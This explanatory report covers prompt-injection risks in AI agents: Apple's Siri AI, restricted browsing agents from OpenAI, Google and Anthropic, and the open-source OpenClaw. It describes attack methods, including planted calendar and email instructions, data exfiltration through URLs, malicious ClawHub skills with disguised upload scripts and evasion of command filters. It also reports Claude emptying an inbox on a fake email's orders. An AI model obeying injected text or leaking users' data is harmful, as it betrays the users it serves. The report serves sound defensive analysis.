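The engineers worked through an invented app for tea drinkers. Its assistant reads the user's calendar and friends' posts, works out a date for a tea party, and orders the tea. Anyone who sends the user a calendar invitation can therefore put text in front of the model. The engineers described two ways a planted instruction could do harm. It could change the details of an action the user wanted, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. It could also change the action itself, so that when the user asks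 for a summary of an email, the assistant instead opens a web page controlled by the attacker, with the contents of the email attached to the page's URL.

Apple's engineers called the problem "an active research area" and did not present a cure. They advised developers to assess how exposed their apps are and reduce the risk, starting with fixed rules that apply whatever the model outputs, because these are easier to check. Two examples are requiring confirmations and removing sensitive details from text before it reaches the model, so that the model cannot leak them.

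Developers can then add measures that make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. One is to put markers around outside text to tell the model not to trust it. The engineers admitted that an attacker could write a prompt that counteracts the markers. They said Apple had used "some of these" defences in Siri AI but did not specify which.

Apple's privacy protections address a different danger, that Apple or someone who breaches its servers could see users' personal data. When a request is too demanding for the device, Siri AI sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers designed to process personal data without keeping it or showing it to Apple. Outside researchers can inspect the software. But as Scientific American notes, encryption cannot stop an assistant from misusing access the user has given it. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University,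 told the magazine that the difficulty is the chain of permissions connecting a model to many apps.

RSAC Research, a security research group, had already shown that the model that runs on Apple's devices was vulnerable to prompt injection combined with tricks using unusual text characters. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests, according to Fox News. The group told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened the protections in iOS 26.4. AppleInsider reports that Apple did not describe the changes publicly and that there was no evidence of criminals using the attack.

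The RSAC tests show that Apple had a practical problem with prompt injection while it was rebuilding Siri, and that it responded when outsiders reported the problem. The tests took place months after the March 2025 delay, so they cannot explain it. They also took place before Apple introduced Siri AI, so they do not measure how well the new assistant resists attack.

### What Siri AI leaves out

Apple's June announcement does not mention Siri shopping on websites, booking travel, or working on a task for hours while the user does something else. The World Cup demonstration, which ended with an invitation ready to send, indicates the intended scale. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* called the new Siri "practical but plain".

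Even Siri's control of Apple's own apps is incomplete. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reported on 8 November that developers testing iOS 27.3 could already use Siri for some additional tasks. Apple was also considering adding more abilities to keep up with rival AI apps.

The case for a security motive is stronger for these limits than for the 2025 delay. Apple has published a detailed account of the danger, and the Siri it released limits the model to actions whose risk the company can assess. The missing features would also give an attacker more to exploit. Still, Apple had just rebuilt Siri after a two-year struggle, and it might have started with a short list of actions anyway because each one takes time to build and test. Adding actions gradually, in numbered software updates, is consistent with both explanations.

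### Ternus in public and in private

John Ternus held his first earnings call as Apple's chief executive on 2 November 2026. *Apple warns rogue AI agents could 'conceal' and 'manipulate'* (Herrera, 2026) reports that he called agentic capabilities "promising tools for users". He cautioned that users must be fully aware of what access they grant, and stressed security and privacy. Apple's annual filing, published the next day, also warned investors about agents.

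AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) took Ternus's remarks to mean that Apple wants Siri to have agentic tools, but not until it can be sure that users understand the risks. That is a firmer commitment than Ternus made in Herrera's account, where he described something users need to know but did not say what Apple would do if they failed to learn it.

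Less than a week later, however, *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) described a private meeting in which Ternus pressed Craig Federighi, the head of software, for a more ambitious AI plan. Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri's engineering, was considering his future at the company. *El CEO de Apple exigiría al jefe de software una estrategia* (Montoro, 2026) reported that Ternus wanted to go beyond the basic improvements Siri had already received. *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* (Chawake, 2026) reported that an agentic Siri could arrive as early as 2027.

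The articles appeared within two days of each other and describe the same pressure on Federighi, so they probably rest on one original report. They should count as a single account from insiders, which is weaker evidence than Ternus's own words on an earnings call. But Herrera notes that Ternus mostly kept to scripted marketing points on the call, so a private meeting may reveal more about his priorities, if the report of it is accurate.

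Ternus can consistently want engineers to build an agent quickly and want users to understand it before they turn it on. Faster development might even improve safety if it gave Apple more time to test the agent before release. The two goals would conflict if Apple set a 2027 release date and the safeguards were not ready by then. Apple would be under strong pressure to meet any date it announced, because in 2024 it advertised a Siri it could not deliver.

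Apple could also meet Ternus's public condition fairly easily, by showing each user a clear screen that lists what the agent will be able to read and do, and asking the user to agree to it. Users would then know what access they were granting, but an attacker could still use a hostile email to misuse that access and take private documents, even from a user who understood every permission. Ternus's reported remarks do not commit Apple to waiting until prompt injection is solved, and the release of Siri AI suggests that it will not wait.

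If Ternus thinks Apple is moving too slowly, as the reported meeting suggests, then at least part of the gap between Siri and its rivals is something Apple's own leadership did not want. Security may explain why Apple is careful about particular actions, but it would not explain the whole gap.

### Restraint or lateness

Apple's defenders argue that waiting has served its users. Pixel Envy wrote in March 2025 that the delay "may ultimately be good news", because most of the Apple Intelligence features released by then seemed rushed and faulty. After the June 2026 announcement, *I'm Glad Apple Isn't Hyping Up Agentic AI (Yet)* (Hardawar, 2026) praised the company for concentrating on usable features. Lovejoy (2026), in *Privacy may still be Apple's savior*, had argued since 2024 that better privacy would make the wait worthwhile. By June 2026 he still had some hope of this but conceded that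 Apple had lost goodwill.

Critics object that a company should show restraint before it promises a feature. Four days after taking up Willison's theory, Gruber published a much harsher article, "Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino", in which he said the delay had "damaged" Apple's credibility (MacRumors, *John Gruber Says 'Something is Rotten' at Apple*, 2025).

Gruber complained that Apple had never shown the features working. He ranked the evidence for a product claim, from a demonstration by the company's own staff, through supervised trials for journalists and public test versions, to a finished release. The personalised Siri had not reached even the lowest of these levels when Apple began to advertise it. Heise suggested that one reason was the growing pressure on Apple, before the 2024 conference, to show that it had a plan for AI. Developers were angry too. In one of the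 reactions that Tsai (2025) collected, Todd Heberlein called the episode Apple's biggest product blunder since its failure to produce a modern operating system in the 1990s.

The criticism continued after Siri AI came out. Chawake (2026), in *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, warned on 23 November that Apple's slow release cycle could leave Siri behind faster competitors. Apple had delivered in 2026 what it promised for 2025, but it still trailed firms that had moved on to more independent agents.

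On the 2025 delay, Apple's critics have the stronger argument. Apple deserves some credit for holding back software that failed so often, but it had created the problem by advertising that software too early. It is less fair to say that Apple found a respectable excuse for being late. Willison and Gruber had offered it one within a day or so of the announcement, and Apple could have hinted that it was protecting people's private data, but Walker told staff that the product did not work well enough.

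The accusation has more force in late 2026. Apple now talks about security and access when it discusses agents, and it has done real work on both. But if the reports about Ternus are right, Apple is also trying to catch up, and its public emphasis on caution makes the delay look deliberate.

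## Web-browsing agents released with restrictions

Siri AI can choose only from actions that developers have described to Apple in advance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released agents without this restriction, which operate ordinary websites by clicking and typing as a person would. These agents can encounter an attacker's text on almost any page, and they often work in accounts where the user is already logged in. All three companies acknowledged the danger of prompt injection but still released the agents, at first mainly to paying customers and with certain sites or actions restricted. OpenAI and Anthropic have since relaxed some of those limits.

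### Who got the agents, and with what limits

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to American subscribers on its Pro plan, which cost $200 a month. Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, came out on 17 July 2025 for several paid plans and could also run code and access the user's email and files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, lists tasks the agent should refuse, including gambling, buying regulated goods and transferring money between accounts. OpenAI also blocked certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. It switched off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations so that a prompt injection could not extract it.

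OpenAI released its web browser, Atlas, to Mac users worldwide on 21 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), free users could download the browser, but only Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got a preview of its agent mode. The agent worked in the user's own browser, where they might be logged in to their accounts. OpenAI barred it from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions, and opening other apps or files on the computer.

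OpenAI retired Atlas on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after launch, apparently not for security reasons. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to a desktop app and a Chrome extension, and says the app will handle downloads and account logins.

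On 15 October 2026 OpenAI also gave the extension control of the user's open tabs, so that it could fill in forms, send messages and download files. OpenAI had barred its Atlas agent from downloading files a year earlier, but now advertised downloads as a feature. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered the extension on every ChatGPT plan but did not make clear whether every plan included tab control.

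Google published the security design for its Chrome agent on 8 December 2025, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). In January 2026, it released the agent, called auto browse, to American subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans. The agent can visit banking and medical sites, but Chrome asks the user first. Google also offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of the agent's security boundaries.

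Anthropic began more cautiously, announcing on 26 August 2025 a pilot of its Chrome extension for 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that Anthropic blocked financial sites and sites with pirated content, and required users to confirm risky actions such as purchases. By late August 2026 the extension was open to every paying subscriber, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The company's current safety guidance says that Claude still cannot visit adult or pirated-content sites, but Anthropic now lets it open financial sites with the user's permission.

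All these agents went first to subscribers, which could reflect the cost of running them as easily as their danger. The barred actions are better evidence of a security motive. Stopping an agent from downloading files saves little computing power, but it removes one way for an attacker to get malware onto the computer. Anthropic also explained its wider release by citing defences it had added since the pilot, which is consistent with having waited for a fix. OpenAI presented the return of downloads as a product improvement. It had been strengthening its defences in the meantime but did not say that any particular one had made downloads safe.

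### What the restrictions do and what they cost

In logged-out mode, OpenAI's Atlas agent had no access to the user's accounts, so an attacker could not use it to search a mailbox or spend money from an account. The agent could still compare hotel prices or read reviews, but it could not check an order, answer an email or use a saved address. OpenAI let users choose the mode and recommended it whenever a task did not need an account, though many of the tasks people would most like to hand over do need one.

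When an agent has to be logged in, the company can require the user to watch it. ChatGPT agent had a Watch Mode that began when it entered a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, and lasted for the rest of the task. If the user became inactive or left the conversation, the agent stopped. Atlas kept a similar pause for sites such as banks. Supervision lets the user notice when the agent does something it shouldn't, but it removes most of the benefit of delegating, since someone who has to watch an agent pay a bill could have paid it themselves. It also works poorly against an attack that takes a second or two. OpenAI similarly advises people who use Chrome with Codex, its programming agent, to avoid sending it highly sensitive data unless they are there to review each step.

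Confirmation steps interrupt the user only before certain actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the test cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in at least 99.9% of the most serious cases, such as payments. These tests covered mistakes, so they do not show how often the agent would still ask if a hostile page had told it not to.

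Some of Chrome's confirmations do not depend on the model. Chrome checks each site's address against a fixed list of sensitive sites, and it asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model never sees. The guarantee is weaker for purchases and messages, because Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". Frequent requests also take up the user's time and attention, and people who approve nearly all of them, as Claude Code users do, may have stopped reading them. Even so, according to Anthropic's permissions guide for the Chrome extension, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation, even on sites where the user has chosen to always allow actions.

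Blocking a category of sites does not rely on the judgement of the user or the model. If the software will not open a bank's website, no injection can make the agent transfer money there. But the agent then cannot do harmless banking tasks either, such as looking up a balance. Block lists are also incomplete. Anthropic admits that it has probably missed some sites in the categories it blocks and asks users to report them. The most valuable target for a thief may be the mailbox, which a company can hardly block without making a personal assistant pointless.

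Another approach limits which sites the agent can use together. Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one website from reading the user's data on another. An agent can undo this protection because it reads both sites and can copy text between them. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, University of Washington researchers used a malicious page to steal data from another site through the agent in Atlas. They found that, if an injection succeeded, the conditions for the same attack also existed in Chrome's agent, Anthropic's extension and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity.

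Google gives Chrome's agent two lists of sites for each task. The agent may only read sites on one list, but may read and act on sites on the other. An agent shopping for a recipe's ingredients might be allowed to read the recipe site but type only on the grocer's. A separate component decides which sites are relevant, without seeing any web content that could mislead it. Chrome also checks web addresses that the model composes and allows only known, public ones, because an attacker could get the agent to send out private data inside an address.

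These limits make it harder for the agent to follow an unexpected lead, such as a cheaper shop it finds halfway through a task. Parker acknowledges that the right balance is hard to find in advance. The first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent could act. The limits also offer no protection when a single site, such as a webmail service, has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

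The last of the main restrictions is a second model that checks the actions the first one proposes. The model that plans Chrome's next step has to read web pages, so a page can mislead it. Google's checking model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only the user's goal and a description of the proposed action. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the agent is about to open the user's bank account, the critic can veto the step and have the planner try again. Hiding the page from the critic protects it from planted text but also removes context, so it may block a sensible step or allow a harmful one that looks relevant.

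Anthropic uses a similar check to replace user confirmations. Its extension now approves actions by default when a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, labels them safe and consistent with the user's request. Other detectors scan each page or email for signs of injection before Claude acts on it. Anthropic says the approval check is the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code, where an outside researcher reported a successful attack last summer. Because users rarely refuse a request for approval, a good classifier could well protect them better than approving each action themselves. But if the classifier wrongly approves an action, the user has no chance to review it first.

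Any check of this kind depends on what the user asked for. Forwarding an email is plainly outside a request to order a particular book, but it could be part of a request to deal with the morning's mail. In December 2025, OpenAI advised Atlas users to avoid instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because a vague task makes it easier for hidden text to steer the agent.

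### How often attacks succeed

Companies measure these defences by attacking their own agents and counting how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. The newest results are far better than those of 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the document. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

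The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (three divided by 129, the usual 95% limit when a test records no successes). This calculation also assumes that real attackers resemble the testers.

Anthropic retired an older test because its attacks no longer worked on the newest models, and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. Without added safeguards, these succeeded in 3.8% of the cases where Opus 5 encountered them. With the detectors and the action checker on, none succeeded. With both defences on, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model, all in scenarios that Anthropic says were low-severity.

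The table lists these results alongside earlier ones for Claude as a browser agent. The April figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page that reproduces data from Anthropic. Each test used different attacks, so the percentages can be compared only within a test.

| Test | Model | Model alone | With added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026, attacks from professional testers | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
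| August 2026, attacks from professional testers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, using the defences of November 2025 |
| April 2026, 148 scenarios | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |
| April 2026, 148 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| August 2025, 123 test cases | Claude in the first Chrome pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |

The Opus 4.5 row is a reason to be careful with low numbers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported "significant progress" on the extension's resistance to attacks, measured with an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. The same generation of defences hardly helped against the stronger attacks of 2026. The 0% for Opus 5 covers only attacks that testers had devised by August 2026, and Anthropic expects attackers to find new methods.

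OpenAI's most detailed recent figures are for GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an update of 3 August 2026 in which OpenAI reported two kinds of attack separately. When an automated attacker, typing as the user, tried to override the model's rules, it succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks through instructions hidden in emails, web pages or files, the kind a browser agent mostly faces, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average.

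TechRepublic notes that such percentages do not measure the probability of a breach in real use. Some attacks never reach an agent, and other safeguards may stop those that do. But an attacker can put the same text in front of many people. If a planted web page reached 10,000 agents and 3.77% of them obeyed, the attack would have 377 victims.

Results also depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, which appear to come from tests of Opus 4.6 operating a computer. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had broken through in 78.6% of cases, and safeguards reduced this only to 57.1%. Publishing only the single-attempt figure would have made the model look much safer against a persistent attacker than it was. Sending 200 emails costs almost nothing, although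 a real attacker would often not learn which ones had nearly worked.

Newer models resist repeated attacks better. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan that was not specific to browsers, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In the April data, which compare 14 models from several companies, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview in 4.8% of cases and against the weakest of Google's Gemini models in 75.6%. That comparison tested models without Chrome's site limits or its critic, so it is weak evidence of how safe auto browse is. Google could settle the matter by publishing its own numbers. Parker writes that engineers use attack success rates to judge every change to the Chrome agent, but does not give the rates.

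The 2025 test results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what the companies knew when they released their first agents. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with more access to private data than its predecessor, Operator, even though it was less resistant to data theft in tests. It resisted web pages that tried to make it fetch private information and send it out in 67% of cases, compared with 75% for Operator running an earlier model, o3. It also refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, less reliably (89% against 98%). The data-theft tests covered only the model, and the finished product also had monitors, confirmations and Watch Mode.

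Anthropic also published troubling test results with its pilot. In one test, a fake email told Claude to delete the user's messages for security reasons, and Claude emptied the inbox without asking. Added defences cut the attacks' overall success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison (2025) called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. Anthropic's decisions to limit the pilot to a small group and not to recommend the autonomous mode it had tested partly reflected the same concern.

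After Atlas came out, outside security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could change what its agent did, Fortune (2025) reports. These demonstrations prove that an attack is possible but don't measure how often it would work. Companies measure success rates in their own tests, but each company chooses the attacks, the scoring and what to publish. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in tests of the model's alignment does not establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to prompt injection tests in which no attack succeeds.

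In *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, Borah (2026) objects to relying on success rates for a different reason. He argues that companies can fix particular bugs, but no patch changes the authority the agent has while it works. A lower success rate makes theft less likely but doesn't reduce how much a thief can take. Logged-out browsing and site limits do reduce it, so they remain useful even for a model that has passed every test.

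### The case for releasing with a warning

OpenAI has not claimed that its agents are safe from prompt injection. When it launched Atlas, it wrote that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". Two months later it compared prompt injection to online scams and social engineering, which people reduce but never eliminate. It said that the nature of the attack made firm guarantees difficult and that it expected to work on the problem for years. It says it wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a capable, security-aware colleague. Such a colleague can occasionally be fooled, so this standard accepts some successful attacks.

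When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he would describe it to his own family as experimental and would not yet use it for high-stakes tasks or with a lot of personal information. He accepted that attackers might trick agents in ways OpenAI could not predict. OpenAI would therefore "warn users heavily" and leave them free to use the agent carefully if they wished. He advised them to give it only the access a task required. He supported releasing it on these terms because he thought society and the technology would have to adapt to each other, and OpenAI needed to learn from real use.

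Releasing an agent with restrictions has considerable advantages. A laboratory cannot anticipate every website and every trick, and problems found among a small group of early users do less damage than the same problems found after everyone has the product. Anthropic, for example, says that monitoring real use is one source of the attacks on which it trains Claude. Some people also have a lot to gain from an agent and little to lose, and someone who wants help comparing sofas on public websites has no reason to wait until a model can be trusted with a bank account.

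A warning helps only if the reader can judge the risk, and most people cannot do that for a browsing agent. The attacker's text may be invisible, and users do not know how often attacks succeed, how many are in circulation or which websites contain them. The Atlas announcement told users to "weigh the tradeoffs" when deciding what information to give the agent, but it did not include an attack success rate. Even a specialist would struggle to turn the figures in a system card into the chance of losing a particular document. When a company with a security team and thousands of hours of testing cannot predict the attacks, leaving the decision to customers mostly shifts the responsibility to them.

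Analysts at the research firm Gartner advised companies to ban AI browsers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. A company's IT department can decide whether to follow that advice. A home user has to rely on the warning, and, as with Recall, the people who write to that user have no say.

The warnings also conflict with the products' intended uses. OpenAI advised people to give agents narrow tasks and to stay logged out where possible. But it promoted Atlas with examples such as ordering groceries and reading through a team's past documents, which usually require logging in. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, it made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs such as working through hundreds of emails. This helps people with full inboxes, but it also exposes the model to hundreds of messages from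 strangers.

Altman's argument is convincing for a limited trial among volunteers who don't give the agent access to sensitive accounts. It becomes weaker as the audience grows, because later users are less likely to know what prompt injection is and more likely to treat the agent as a finished product. The company then needs protections that work for people who never read the warning. Google's site limits and the automatic checks in Chrome and Claude are attempts to provide them, and they address this problem better than a longer warning would.

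## OpenClaw: an open-source agent released with few restrictions

Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, where it can read files, run programs and use online accounts. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, quotes Ben Seri, a co-founder of the security firm Zafran, on its appeal: "The only rule is that it has no rules." OpenAI, Google and Anthropic decide which websites their agents may open and when the agents must stop and ask the user, while OpenClaw leaves most of those decisions to the person who installs it.

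### From Clawdbot to the OpenClaw Foundation

Steinberger's project appeared on GitHub on 24 November 2025, according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* traces the project to a podcast on which he asked why he had no agent to look over his other agents. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a lobster-themed pun on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January. He didn't like that name and changed it to OpenClaw three days later.

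Interest in OpenClaw surged around the time it was renamed. Another developer had just launched Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people watch, and the site brought OpenClaw a lot of publicity. Many enthusiasts bought a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to run their agent day and night.

On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. Sam Altman said Steinberger would work on the company's next generation of personal agents. The Information later reported that volunteers still managed OpenClaw and had to choose between keeping it an experimental hacker project and building a tool that companies could rely on. Vincent Koc, an early maintainer, became the foundation's chief architect, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

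The attention OpenClaw received was hard on its creator. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) reports his account of leaked private phone numbers, daily security incidents and many AI-written code contributions. He had stopped using OpenClaw himself. The project had issued 106 stable versions in 230 days, then went almost seven weeks without one while its developers rebuilt the foundations. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August, with work from 933 contributors. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to almost every part of the program, including installation, memory, skills and security.

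### How it works

OpenClaw does not contain a language model of its own. It connects a model such as Claude or GPT to the user's computer and to the chat apps on their phone. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, describe its parts, through which a typical request passes as follows:

1. The user sends a message in an app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord.
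2. A program called the gateway, usually on the user's machine, checks who sent it. OpenClaw then combines the message with the chat history, the agent's stored memory and instructions for the tools it may use.
3. The model receives the combined text and starts the usual agent loop. Its actions can include opening a file, controlling a browser, sending an email, or running a command in the shell, the part of an operating system that accepts typed commands.
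4. When the task is finished, the agent replies in the chat app.

OpenClaw is unusually flexible because it has access to the shell and can install any software it lacks. When Scientific American's reporter forwarded some voice memos, the agent found transcription software online, installed it and saved the transcripts to the desktop. He also told it to set up whatever it needed to call him, and it called as he was finishing the article.

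People can extend the agent with skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with code. They can write their own or download other people's from a public registry called ClawHub. OpenClaw also keeps files that describe the agent's personality, its owner and what it has learned, and the agent can rewrite these files as it works. This memory saves the owner from repeating things, but it also allows a successful prompt injection to keep affecting the agent after the conversation ends.

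An OpenClaw installation connected to a mailbox has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Skills add another danger, because OpenClaw treats their text as trusted instructions and their code can run without the model reading it.

### Restrictions left to the user

By default, OpenClaw's tools run directly on the user's machine, with full access when the owner is giving the instructions. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, worked in a virtual machine on OpenAI's servers, and Microsoft gave its Windows agent a separate account. Users can confine OpenClaw to a container, a lighter kind of sandbox, but Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw did not enforce this isolation. The strength of the isolation depended on how each user had configured the container software.

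OpenClaw also did not stop users from giving it the high-stakes tasks that OpenAI had told its agent to refuse. Researchers could connect it to a real account with Stripe, a payment service, and have it issue refunds. It had a filter that could hold shell commands for approval, but the filter recognised commands by their text, so attackers could disguise a command by splitting it across lines or abbreviating an option.

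OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a page from early January, called giving an AI agent shell access "spicy" and told users that no setup was perfectly secure. It described the program as both a product and an experiment.

Later versions added more protection. Most chat channels now answer an unknown sender with a pairing code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores that person's messages until the owner approves the code. According to OpenClaw's access guide, the owner has to deliberately change a setting to let anyone give the agent orders. The current version of OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults "conservative" and describes a command that checks whether an installation differs from them.

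Approving senders stops a stranger from commanding the agent directly, but does little against instructions hidden in an email that the owner asks the agent to summarise. The controls also rely on trust among everyone who can reach an installation. OpenClaw warns against sharing one agent among people who might be hostile to each other, because it was designed for a single trusted operator.

Version 2.0 made OpenClaw much easier to install, but The Register criticised it for leaving sandbox isolation off by default and for storing passwords and access keys unencrypted. Someone who would have given up at the command line in January could therefore have a working agent by September, with most of the same power over the computer.

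### Installations open to the internet

The gateway was meant to accept connections only from the machine it ran on. Many people who wanted to reach their agent from elsewhere, or who rented a server for it, left the gateway open to the internet. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attacks, writes that on 25 January a security researcher reported finding hundreds of exposed control panels. He could read the credentials for connected apps through these panels, and he gained full control of the container an agent ran in just by chatting with it.

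Security firms then began counting the installations exposed to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for pages with the control panel's title and found 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a token, a secret string that works like a password, so someone who found an installation could not necessarily get into it.

In February the firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed OpenClaw installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The count soon passed 135,000, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the company flagged 35.4% of observed installations as vulnerable, and warns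 of flaws that let an attacker run programs on the machine remotely. Infosecurity Magazine gives the company's figure as 63%, presumably for a different date or a broader definition. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, though this does not show that OpenClaw caused them.

Estimates of how many OpenClaw installations faced the internet in late March are hard to reconcile. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, cites reports of more than 500,000, over 15,000 of them directly exploitable. Censys, which checked for the program's characteristic responses, could confirm only 63,070 on 31 March. A looser search may include dead servers, copies and unrelated pages, so the lower figure is the safer count of running installations.

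Sources also disagree about who was at fault for the exposure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the control panel accepted connections from any network by default, but Censys and OpenClaw's documentation both describe a default that accepts connections only from the local machine. The documentation lists an exception for container images, ready-made packages that people often use on rented servers, and this may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, a company that hosts an agent on its own servers can correct a bad setting for everyone at once, whereas OpenClaw's developers had to wait for each owner to notice.

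### Flaws in the program

An attacker could exploit the most serious early flaw, CVE-2026-25253, by getting a user to click a link. OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, so the attacker could supply the address of a hostile server. When the victim clicked, the page connected to that server without asking and sent it the victim's token. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (June 2026), the token gave the attacker full control of the agent and let them run any code on the machine. Keeping the gateway off the internet was not enough to prevent the attack, because the victim's own browser made the connection.

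Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 security advisories (formal notices of a flaw) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and sorted them by the part of the program affected. The gateway had the most, with 121, seven of them critical. The connections to chat apps had 119, often because OpenClaw identified trusted people by details that the sender could change, such as a display name. Only 11 concerned the text that the model reads, where prompt injection takes place.

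The number of advisories could be misleading. Most describe ordinary programming errors that developers can fix, and that would have needed fixing even if nobody could deceive the model. Prompt injection is a persistent weakness of the models themselves, so few people would report it as a flaw in OpenClaw. The total also reflects how many researchers were looking. A less popular program with equally careless code might have had a tenth as many advisories.

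Suwansathit and colleagues showed that the flaws described in three OpenClaw advisories, none rated critical, combined to form a complete route from a model's tool call to control of the host computer, without a password. They blame a design in which each part of OpenClaw made its own decisions about whom to trust. Developers could repair one part and leave the route partly open through another.

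### Malicious skills

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a person needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old to publish a skill on ClawHub. Attackers gave their skills names resembling those of popular skills and inflated the download counts. Once installed, the skills stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. By 5 February, investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

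*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious example. A skill for editing PowerPoint presentations included an instruction to always run a backup script after saving. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. The instruction looks like good practice, and many honest programs upload files, so someone who checked only the instruction or only the script could easily have approved it.

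Several teams have counted malicious skills, with different methods:

| Team | Skills examined | Confirmed or reported malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi Security, later update | more than 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

Snyk's figure is a minimum because its researchers confirmed the 76 by hand and did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged, according to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). The lower share in April probably means that ClawHub had become safer on average, as legitimate skills multiplied and moderators removed malicious ones. By 15 July, only 23 of Zhao and colleagues' 627 were still identifiable. None of these studies counts victims, and a single popular malicious skill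 could do more harm than hundreds that nobody installed.

ClawHub added automatic scanning, including checks by VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs. The scanning helped only partly. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that already claimed to have security checks. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that the scanners often gave conflicting results. Limiting Siri AI to declared actions avoids much of this difficulty but also rules out the open-ended abilities that attracted people to OpenClaw.

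### A live test of the agent

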